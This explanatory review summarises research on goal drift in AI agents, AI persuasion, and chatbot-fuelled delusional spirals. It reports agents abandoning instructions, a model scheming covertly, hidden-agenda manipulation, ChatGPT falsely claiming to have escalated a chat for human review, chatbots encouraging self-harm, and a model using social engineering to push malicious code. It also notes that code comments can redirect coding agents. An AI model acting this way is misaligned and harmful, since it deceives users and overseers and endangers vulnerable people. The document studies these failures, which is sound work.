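An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a trading account. Arike and colleagues simulated a fund in which an agent bought and sold shares every quarter. Its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, though none ordered it to switch. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily as a means to its real goal of cutting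 emissions, then return to that goal by itself.

The two drift scores are

drift through action = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_e − ψ_b)

where φ is the share of the budget that the agent invests in suitable shares, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in unsuitable ones. The letter b marks a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal, and e marks the run under evaluation.

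Suppose the agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies in both runs, but high-emission companies make up 5% of its final portfolio in the baseline and 35% in the other run. Its score is 0 for action and 0.30 for inaction, because it buys low-emission shares as it did in the baseline but keeps more high-emission ones. Unlike the KL divergence between two models, these scores do not depend on wording.

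Small average scores can be misleading because the formulas set negative differences to zero. If one run is 0.1 worse than its baseline and another is 0.1 better, the average score is 0.05, even though the average difference is zero.

In the hardest version, which combined the temporary goal with pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. It never drifted through action in 240 runs with a temporary goal, and drifted only slightly through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters of the temporary goal.

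Claude's success depended on a forceful prompt, which called the assigned goal its "one and only goal". In the pressure-only test, the researchers also tried a prompt that simply stated the goal. When that goal was profit and the emails argued for lower emissions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both had action scores above 0.9 out of 1. How prone to drift the same model appeared could vary from hardly at all to highly, depending on a few sentences in its instructions and on its assigned goal.

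### Distance from the instructions or copying

Arike and colleagues also tested two possible causes of this drift, the first being distance from the instructions. They replaced the whole temporary-goal phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than in the original runs, with one exception among the scores, so distance alone explains little of it. However, the test doesn't fully rule out that the instructions' influence fades, because a repeated token gives the model no other goal to follow.

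The second was pattern matching, a form of self-continuation. The researchers kept the messages to the agent but replaced its earlier replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to drift most here too.

This evidence is only suggestive, as Arike and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that copies the nonsense buys no shares, and the formula counts that as drift even though the agent hasn't adopted another goal. Most of the correlations with the original test were also not statistically significant.

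In a third test, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude drifted more when it continued one by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences weren't significant either, but later researchers pursued the idea with newer models.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulated fund with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They changed the score so that it describes the portfolio at one moment and can return to zero if the agent recovers:

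D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/B

S is the money in suitable shares, M is the money in unsuitable shares, and B is the total budget. An agent with $60 in suitable shares, $20 in unsuitable shares and $20 in cash scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift in 30 quarters. They then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters while drifting from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning often recognised the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. All the models inherited the same GPT-4o mini run's history, so a different history might have changed the ranking.

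When the inherited history included 32 quarters of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to a score of zero. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. They may have done this partly because they misunderstood the budget. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares already in the portfolio.

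A model's past actions can also keep it from adopting a new goal. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. This is better evidence of self-continuation than the nonsense replies, because the models kept doing something meaningful after their instructions had changed.

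In a second simulation, an agent was instructed to sort emergency-room patients by putting insured people first, while messages from the hospital urged it to put the sickest first. Most newer models recovered much better from GPT-4o mini's history in this simulation than in the fund simulation, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler. An agent that started putting the sickest patients first would get a high drift score, though few people would call that a change for the worse.

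### When the arguments match a model's values

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and told them to favour one value over another, such as speed over security. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite value, some written as friendly tips and others as warnings of legal trouble.

GPT-5 mini had hardly drifted in the simulated fund, but it did in this experiment. It was instructed to skip a repeated security check to save time, and by the ninth task it was ignoring that instruction in every run. When a judge counted only deliberate violations, the rate rose from 0% to 100% over the same tasks. The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the rise. GPT-5 mini drifted little when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

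Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke the speed instruction but drifted towards privacy and security in the other two pairs of values. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Under pressure from comments about lost accuracy, it sometimes exported people's data without anonymizing it.

Saebo and colleagues conclude that models more readily abandon an instruction that conflicts with values they already hold. Some of this drift may be reasonable, since a careful engineer might also refuse to store passwords in code after a warning from the security team. But anyone who can add comments to the code can exploit this tendency by inventing a security concern.

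### Effects of a persuasive chat on later work

In the experiments above, the arguments concerned the task itself. In *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether persuasion on one subject changes how an agent works on another. An agent discussed a controversial issue, such as whether people should protect their own privacy online without government rules, and then wrote code or researched an unrelated question on the web. The table gives average results, mostly from the small model GPT-4.1 nano.

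| Before the task | Web research time | Websites visited | Coding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 83 s | 2.47 | 21 s |
| Neutral chat | 61 s | 2.08 | 51 s |
| Persuasive chat | 96 s | 2.42 | 25 s |

Agents took 56% longer on web research after a persuasive chat than after a neutral one, but half as long on coding. Jeong and colleagues interpret these differences as persuasion carrying over into later work. However, the results after a persuasive chat were close to those after no chat, while the results after a neutral chat differed from both. Agents that had changed their stated view also behaved much like those that hadn't, and more persuadable agents didn't show reliably larger effects. The earlier conversation apparently changed how the agents worked, but there is little evidence that a changed belief was responsible. Results also varied enormously from run to run, and Jeong and colleagues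 called the effects of live persuasion weak and inconsistent in the February version of their paper.

Stating a belief directly in the task prompt, without any persuasion, had a clearer effect. Agents told they held the belief ran 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents told they rejected it and 4.3 for agents given a neutral prompt.

### Drift and hidden objectives

A small experiment posted on an online forum tested whether drift makes a model more likely to *scheme*, meaning to covertly pursue an aim that conflicts with what its overseers want. GPT-5 first drew two Qwen models towards harmful answers by gradually escalating its requests. The Qwen models then had to assess whether a software project was ready for release. A private instruction told them to get the project approved and mentioned a security flaw that the user would never find. GPT-5 rated their private notes,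 public report and final decision for scheming. The models schemed more often after more turns of drift.

One reader objected that the prompt had supplied the hidden goal, so the experiment revealed more about instruction following than about scheming. The experimenters replied that they claimed only that a model that has drifted is more likely to pursue a hidden goal covertly, not that drift creates such goals.

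The objection is strong, even though the experiment included control conversations of the same length. The control models received the same private instruction, so the instruction alone can't explain a difference between them and the other models. But the other models had just received a series of increasingly harmful requests, and those that had complied may have just kept doing as they were told. GPT-5 also chose when to stop each conversation, so the longer ones may have differed in other ways, such as how resistant the model was at first. Repeating the experiment without the private instruction could test whether drift leads to covert aims at all.

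### From debates and agent tasks to persuasion

The debates most closely resemble a persuader facing counterarguments, since each model argued for a position while hearing the case against it. They suggest that Dana could change the assistant's view of well projects while it tries to change hers. But Geng and colleagues questioned the models after the debate and did not measure whether the models argued less forcefully during it. An assistant could say when questioned separately that it now doubts the charity, but keep asking for $20.

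Inherited drift also seems likely to matter in persuasive chats. A company may replace the model behind its assistant mid-conversation, and the new model then receives every appeal the old one wrote. The fund experiments suggest that some models would continue drifting in the same direction, even if they would never have started on their own. This finding may not carry over to persuasive chats, because the same models behaved very differently in the emergency-room experiments, where the job was fairly similar.

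The fund experiment is less useful for judging whether an assistant has abandoned its goal in a chat, because the fund's agent isn't trying to persuade anyone who can refuse. In a separate test by Menon and colleagues, a user message directly contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user. In Dana's chat, the user is also the person the assistant is trying to persuade. If she tells the assistant to stop asking for money and it stops, it has abandoned its goal by the fund experiment's standard, but it has also followed its instruction to leave the decision to her.

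The agent studies are least informative about tactic escalation because their scores record only which goal or value the agent's actions served, not how the agent treated people along the way. An agent that bought all the right shares but lied to the pension trustees would have a drift score of zero. The coding study did test limits on how an agent may do its job, which resemble the instruction to state only what is true. Its results suggest that models would follow that instruction if they value honesty as much as security, but none of its three pairs of values included honesty.

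## Studies with human participants

Most studies ask for people's views only before and after a conversation, so they can't show whether people change their minds in the first few messages or keep shifting throughout. If the change happens early, an appeal to guilt at turn 5 would have little further effect, whereas if views keep shifting, the later messages may matter most.

### Asking after every message

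The June 2026 study by Moore and colleagues is an exception, because people rated their belief after each of GPT-5's messages. The American participants discussed claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". GPT-5 argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or below out of 100, and against it otherwise. In the main version, a conversation had four turns and lasted at most ten minutes. The overall change is

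Δ = s × (b₁ − b₀)

where b₀ and b₁ are the ratings before and after the chat, and s is 1 if GPT-5 supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who goes from 80 to 65 while GPT-5 argues against the claim scores 15.

Ratings that are extreme by chance tend to move back towards the middle, and GPT-5 always argued against the person's starting side, so some of this change would have happened anyway. The researchers therefore had a control group chat about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Ratings changed more in the other groups than in the control group, whether people typed, spoke aloud or discussed a decision of their own, such as leaving a job. However, the published totals leave only nine people for the control group.

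To see when the change happened, Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. In one group, 44 people ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 moved a lot early on, drifted partly back and then levelled off, ending about 44 points closer on average. The average for all 84 is 23 points, which doesn't describe either group well.

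The two groups may not reflect two kinds of people, because the sorting method always produces the number of groups it is set to produce, and the researchers note that total movement largely determined who went where. The drift back could also be partly due to chance, because a random jump in an early rating makes a person more likely to be sorted among the movers. Repeated questions may also encourage people to stick to their last answer, which would make late messages look weaker than they are.

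Some other evidence is consistent with early movement. The language models in Tan and colleagues' tests also changed most after the first message, and Argyle (2025) found no evidence that a conversation with an AI persuaded people much more than a single generic message. However, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies in which the choice between a conversation and a one-off message accounted for part of the large variation in results. It is still unclear how much the later turns add.

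### A model of how beliefs change

Moore and colleagues also modeled the target using a *Bayesian network*, a set of beliefs, each with a probability, linked so that a change in one changes the others. For instance, the claim about social media might depend on the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span. The networks had between three and four supporting beliefs on average.

The software splits each of the persuader's messages into separate arguments and works out which belief each argument concerns, which way it pushes and how relevant it is. It then adjusts the probabilities. It also gives more weight to logic, emotion or authority, depending on which the target is supposed to find convincing.

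Suppose Dana thinks there is an 80% chance that her gift will do good if the wells stay in working order, and a 20% chance if they don't. If w is the probability she gives to the wells staying in order, her belief that the gift will do good is

0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w

If facts about repairs raise w from 0.5 to 0.7, her belief in the gift rises from 50% to 62%. Even if she becomes certain about the wells, that belief can't go above 80%. An assistant that keeps making the same point will therefore have less and less effect, which is one possible reason for the levelling off. The network explains the drift back less well, since its beliefs change only in response to messages.

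The model predicts individuals' final beliefs only slightly better than the alternatives. Moore and colleagues compared its final beliefs with those of 76 people who had reported their supporting beliefs on one subject. The average error was about 14.3 points out of 100, compared with 14.5 for an ordinary simulated target and 15.1 when another person with similar starting beliefs served as the prediction. The researchers treat these small gaps as a pilot result.

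### Whether more manipulation works better

The same study gives mixed evidence on emotional appeals. GPT-5.1 rated each of the persuader's messages for logic, emotion and authority. In 32 conversations on the standard claims, and in 750 older debates, greater use of authority was associated with less persuasion, while logic and emotion showed no clear association. In a separate analysis, people who received more emotional messages were more likely to be among the movers.

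These analyses use each conversation's average ratings, so they don't show whether people shifted just after an emotional message. Moore and colleagues have the data to check this, though 32 conversations are probably too few for a reliable answer.

The March 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues had a much larger sample, with 10,101 people in nine experiments across the UK, the US and India. About a third read information cards, and the others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro. The version with only a covert goal was instructed not to deceive people or invent information.

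The researchers recorded whether people strengthened a view that already matched the goal or reversed one that opposed it. They also asked people to make two commitments, for example to sign a petition and to give up part of a bonus payment.

| Domain | What people decided | Gemini compared with cards | Manipulative instructions compared with covert goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy | More effective on three of four measures | No clear difference |
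| Finance | How to divide money between a safe and a risky fund | More effective on three of four measures | Better at strengthening views, otherwise no clear difference |
| Health | Which of two food supplements to prefer | Mixed, and worse at strengthening views with a covert goal only | Better at reversing views |

The conclusion that more manipulative cues don't consistently bring more success depends mostly on data from one domain. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the public policy chats, where they had checked their LLM judge against human labels. In finance and health, the manipulative instructions did help on some measures, but we don't know how many cues each version used.

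In the policy chats, no cue was associated with whether people signed or gave money. An appeal to guilt, for example, might change how Dana feels about the charity without changing whether she donates.

The baseline cards were one-sided too, so a result close to theirs doesn't mean that Gemini had no influence. In the health experiments, the cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which could be why Gemini did so poorly by comparison. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a finding from American volunteers may not hold elsewhere.

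### Hidden agendas in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master*, published the same month by Shen and colleagues, tested something closer to ordinary chatbot use. Participants chose a practical question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some versions, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. For the investing question, the incentive was commercial. Before and after the conversation, participants rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

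The six conditions came from three choices:

- With no hidden incentive, GPT-4o gave either generic advice or advice based on the person's background and personality.
- With a harmful incentive, such as selling something or making the person dependent on the chatbot, it again gave either generic or personalised advice.
- With a prosocial incentive, it steered people towards something meant to benefit them, in the same two ways.

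Shen and colleagues found no link between belief change and the ratings of four existing automated methods. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they used only the size of the change, not its direction. If a tactic turned a 10-point move away from the hidden agenda into a 10-point move towards it, the size would be 10 in both cases.

They also asked language models to predict the belief change directly. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. A monitor that estimates the effect on a person would therefore often be wrong, though it may do better than one that counts tactics.

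*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment on financial and emotional decisions by 233 people. Its result on explicit tactics was similar. According to Shen and colleagues, a model with only a covert incentive moved people towards harmful options almost as effectively as one that also had explicit psychological strategies.

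### Information and lies

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, which the researchers attribute mainly to how much information AI can supply quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

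In the experiment most like Dana's case, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This suggests her assistant would do better to find more facts about wells than to make her feel guilty.

False information can also persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in a theory as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them much less effective at raising it. A later correction reversed the increase in belief.

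The size of this effect probably won't carry over to Dana, because a ban on lying handicaps someone defending a conspiracy theory more than someone defending a good charity. The effect is still a reason to treat the invented donor at turn 6 differently from the guilt at turn 5. Both count as manipulative cues in the same tally, but only the lie gives Dana a new, false reason to donate.

### Holding a position in a spoken conversation

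In the studies so far, the persuader had the explicit goal of changing someone's mind. By contrast, in *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o only to hold a position, if it was tenable. In this October 2026 experiment, 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, which lasted about ten minutes and 16 turns on average. GPT-4o was assigned one position, the opposite position or no position. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their views.

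People moved towards whichever position GPT-4o argued for, but they moved further when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. They also moved towards that view when GPT-4o had no assigned position, so a model can change people's views without being instructed to persuade them. One explanation is that GPT-4o already leans towards that view and therefore argues for it more effectively.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also labelled whether each conversation was *sycophantic*, meaning that GPT-4o flattered or accommodated the person without really challenging them. It labelled nearly all of them sycophantic. Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, but found that sycophancy affected how people experienced the chat.

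I don't think this rules out an effect, because when almost every conversation gets the same yes-or-no label, there are too few exceptions to compare with. Scoring how sycophantic each reply was would show whether GPT-4o gave in more as the conversation went on.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these conversations took place in a study that people had agreed to join for a few minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. They randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups:

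- One group's chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another group had an ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, which makes an effect as small as 0.034 hard to distinguish from zero.

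The comparison combines how well the arguments worked with how often people encountered them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely mention economic policy, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The open conversation also came at the end, so people probably had less time to forget it. The result therefore doesn't show that a covert argument is weaker than an open one of the same length.

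A chatbot's effect on an election depends on both how persuasive it is and how many people choose to talk to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that survey experiments overstate the danger because a chatbot can't force people to sit through a debate. This objection would apply to experiments such as those in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements among 19,145 people. Tadepalli similarly argues that persuasion in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

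Dana's case is different because she came to the charity's website herself and the assistant brings up money in every message. The open conversation is the better comparison for her, even though the assistant conceals some of what it is doing.

### What a small average can hide

An average shift of 1 point can mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that 98 people in 100 didn't move and the other two moved by 50. In the second case, 21 people in a group of 1,050 would have moved by 50 points, and the researchers wouldn't know in advance which ones.

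About half of the people whose trajectories Moore and colleagues sorted hardly moved, while the rest moved a lot. Costello and colleagues found no consistent difference between the average effects of arguing for and against conspiracy theories, but arguing against them produced more large changes in belief. Researchers should therefore report how many people moved by a large amount, such as 30 points or more, and compare that number with the control group's.

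Even this would miss people who never take part, such as those in a mental health crisis, who are unlikely to sign up for a paid survey. Ethics rules prevent researchers from causing serious harm to find out who is susceptible. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of companionship, mental health chats and the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work. Measuring opinions on economic policy is also a poor way to test whether a chatbot can make someone more dependent or deluded. Records of real conversations can address that question more directly.

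### Why these studies can't show drift

An experimenter who compares tactics has to control them, so it is hard to see how they would have changed on their own. If the prompt tells the assistant to use guilt, an assistant that uses guilt at turn 5 may be following the prompt rather than drifting.

| Study | Model | What the instructions set | When people gave their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | GPT-5 | The side to argue | Before, after each message, and at the end |
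| Akbulut and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | A covert goal, and tactics in one version | Before and after |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o | A hidden incentive and tactics in four of six conditions | Before and after |
| Frantzi and colleagues | GPT-4o | A position in two of three versions | Before and after |

Some of these designs did let the model choose its tactics, including those with GPT-5 and the spoken conversations with GPT-4o. Akbulut and colleagues' judge labelled every reply, so they could have compared the covert-goal version's first replies with its fifth. But they report only an overall rate for each version, which can't show drift.

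Models can also choose manipulative tactics that no experimenter asked for. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an incident from its own testing. A model working on a cyber security challenge used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. An experiment with scripted tactics can't measure how often models do this, or whether it becomes more likely after a refusal.

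A model that chooses its own messages may turn to guilt when a chat is already going badly, which makes it hard to tell whether the guilt caused the bad outcome. To test this, researchers could give a model only a goal and let it write each message freely. Whenever a rater program finds a harsh message, the software would send it to half of the participants and a milder replacement to the rest. Researchers could then use the drafts to check whether the model escalates, and compare the two groups to measure how the harsh message affects people. No participant would receive more pressure than the model would have applied anyway.

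## Records of real chatbot conversations

Records of ordinary chatbot use include conversations with people in crisis, and some of the conversations last for weeks. Unlike Dana's assistant, which the charity had given the job of changing the user's mind, these chatbots had not been assigned to persuade anyone. The records mostly show chatbots adopting the user's own beliefs and enlarging them.

### Three weeks with ChatGPT

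On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he came to believe he had discovered a new form of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that he chatted for a total of 300 hours. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, as Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine*.

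Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcript of over a million words with Brooks' permission. According to Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

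Google's Gemini helped Brooks recognize his delusion. Gemini presumably started without three weeks of its own agreement in its input, which would fit the self-continuation hypothesis. But it was also a different model, which could explain why it responded differently.

Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the episode. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later it claimed that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat. Adler, who had worked at the company for four years, told Nolan that the claims were convincing enough to make him ask whether OpenAI had added the feature. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first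 personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

On Dana's scale, the false report would score 4, like the invented donor. Its coming at the end of the conversation doesn't show that drift caused it, because ChatGPT might have said the same to anyone who asked it to file a report in their first message. Asking in a new chat with the same version of the model would have been an easy control.

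### What OpenAI's classifiers flagged

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of *classifiers*, programs that label messages, for studying users' emotional well-being. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the joint research that produced them. Adler ran some of them on parts of Brooks' transcript. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on live conversations at the time.

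ChatGPT did little to challenge Brooks in that sample, but percentages for the whole sample can't show drift. If it also agreed with 85% of what he wrote on the first day, its rate of agreement stayed the same, and the conversation could still have gone from pi to tractor beams because each new claim was slightly bolder than the last. Running the classifiers separately on the first and last days would show whether the rate changed. They would also need to be run on ordinary chats with GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, since it may also agree often with someone who asks for help with a recipe.

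### Logs from 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest academic collection of such cases, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o and about 12% were with GPT-5. The Stanford-led group is separate from the one that ran the belief-tracing study, although Jared Moore worked on both.

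The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or categories of behaviour, such as a chatbot implying that it is sentient. They then had Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and score how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, and 9 for those about harm. On a test set of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. It did worse on some rare codes. The researchers read every message it had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82 of 133, compared with 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts.

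Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied they were sentient in 21.2%. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic (over 70% and over 80%) and the share of violent thoughts that chatbots encouraged (17% and 33%).

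These rates mainly describe very long chats. The 4,761 conversations had a median of 14 messages but a mean of 82, so a minority of long ones must contain most of the messages.

Moore and colleagues also tested which messages come before a long continuation. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. The analysis holds constant how far through the conversation each message comes, so a longer remainder is almost the same thing as a longer conversation. At the halfway point, for example, 100 messages remain in a chat of 200 and 10 in a chat of 20. The result therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long chats. This could be because such messages keep people talking, or because people who feel attached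 to a chatbot talk to it for longer.

### Replaying real histories to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested the effect of a long history more directly. It used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people in the same collection. The researchers gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and then returned to the original transcript for the next test. GPT-5.1 judged the replies on 16 of the chatbot behaviours.

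The table shows the percentage of replies that contained each kind of behaviour.

| Replies from | Delusional content | Sycophancy | Relationship talk | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2 | 62.2 | 67.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 50.3 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4, replayed | 15.6 | about 21 | 11.1 | under 1 |

The drop from the first row to the second is large, even though GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies. The researchers chose excerpts because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so a second attempt at the same reply will often be better by chance. The original chats may also have included system prompts or memories of other conversations that the replay lacked. GPT-5.4's 15.6% should therefore be compared with 50.3% rather than 86.2%, and the improvement is still big. Other recent models did much worse than GPT-5.4. Grok 4.20 without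 reasoning, for example, produced delusional content in 70% of its replies.

To test the effect of length, the researchers added more of the earlier conversation before the same excerpts. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional content and discouraged violence less when the history was longer.

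Part of that could be self-continuation, since a longer history contains more bad replies to copy. The researchers therefore controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. An extra 100 messages still raised relationship talk by about 6 percentage points and delusional content by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

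This conflicts with Johnson and Huo's analysis of logs from 19 people, in which conversation length made no clear difference after they controlled for earlier bad content. The replay is better evidence because it varies the history while keeping the user's latest message the same. But the extra messages also contain more of the person's delusion and more intimacy with the chatbot, so the effect may come from their content rather than their number. Adding 350 messages about an unrelated topic, such as cooking, would help separate the two.

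As in the fund experiments, the newer models continued replayed conversations in which another model had already drifted. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models might never reach such a point on their own.

### A week of Claude conversations

People who report harm are a tiny and unusual group, so their logs can't show how common such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses a random sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% were with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

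The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could *disempower* someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the AI's, or taking over decisions that depend on their values. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the level of each type of disempowerment in the remaining chats as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a delusion counts as severe distortion of reality, while failing to correct a minor factual error counts as mild.

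About 1,100 conversations in the sample (0.076%) had severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. Signs that a distortion had occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three types, compared with under 1% of those about software.

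The ratings are less precise than their validation suggests. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones.

The study's evidence on change within a conversation comes from 7,200 chats with moderate or severe distortion of reality. Software sorted them into 132 clusters and summarised each one, and Opus 4.5 then coded the summaries. In most clusters, the distortion spread to more beliefs or became more extreme. In one cluster, Claude spent 30 to 50 or more exchanges confirming that the user was under surveillance, while the conspiracy grew to include relatives, colleagues and intelligence services. The most common mechanism overall was sycophantic validation, which users often actively sought.

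The escalation in this result comes partly from how the chats were selected. Only chats that reach at least a moderate level are included, and many chats start with an ordinary question, so those chats had to escalate to be included. A better measure of drift would be the share of conversations rated mild at the fifth message that later become severe.

In separate data from people who had rated Claude's replies, chats with moderate or severe potential also got a thumbs-up more often than average. If developers train models on such ratings, they may reward the behaviour that leads to the spiral. These chats became more common in the feedback data over the year to late 2025, particularly after May. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave feedback had changed.

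### Two parties and no comparison group

Dohnány et al. describe delusional spirals as a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's own biases reinforce each other. The logs fit that description. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages. But the chatbot may have prompted the user to express that interest, and a transcript alone can't show what either would have written to a different partner.

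Replaying a transcript only partly solves this problem. It isolates the model's reply by holding the user's messages fixed, but it can't show how the user would have responded to a better reply. If ChatGPT had firmly disputed Brooks' formula on the second day, he might never have written the third day's messages.

The choice of cases is another problem. All 19 users expressed affection for the chatbot, but perhaps most people who chat that much do. To check, the researchers would need equally long conversations on similar subjects from people who came to no harm. The study of randomly sampled Claude chats includes harmless ones, but it examines each conversation separately, so it would miss a belief that grew over 50 short chats. It has no information on what happened to the person later. Some causes may also lie outside the conversation. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the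 secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who had no history of psychosis but had several risk factors.

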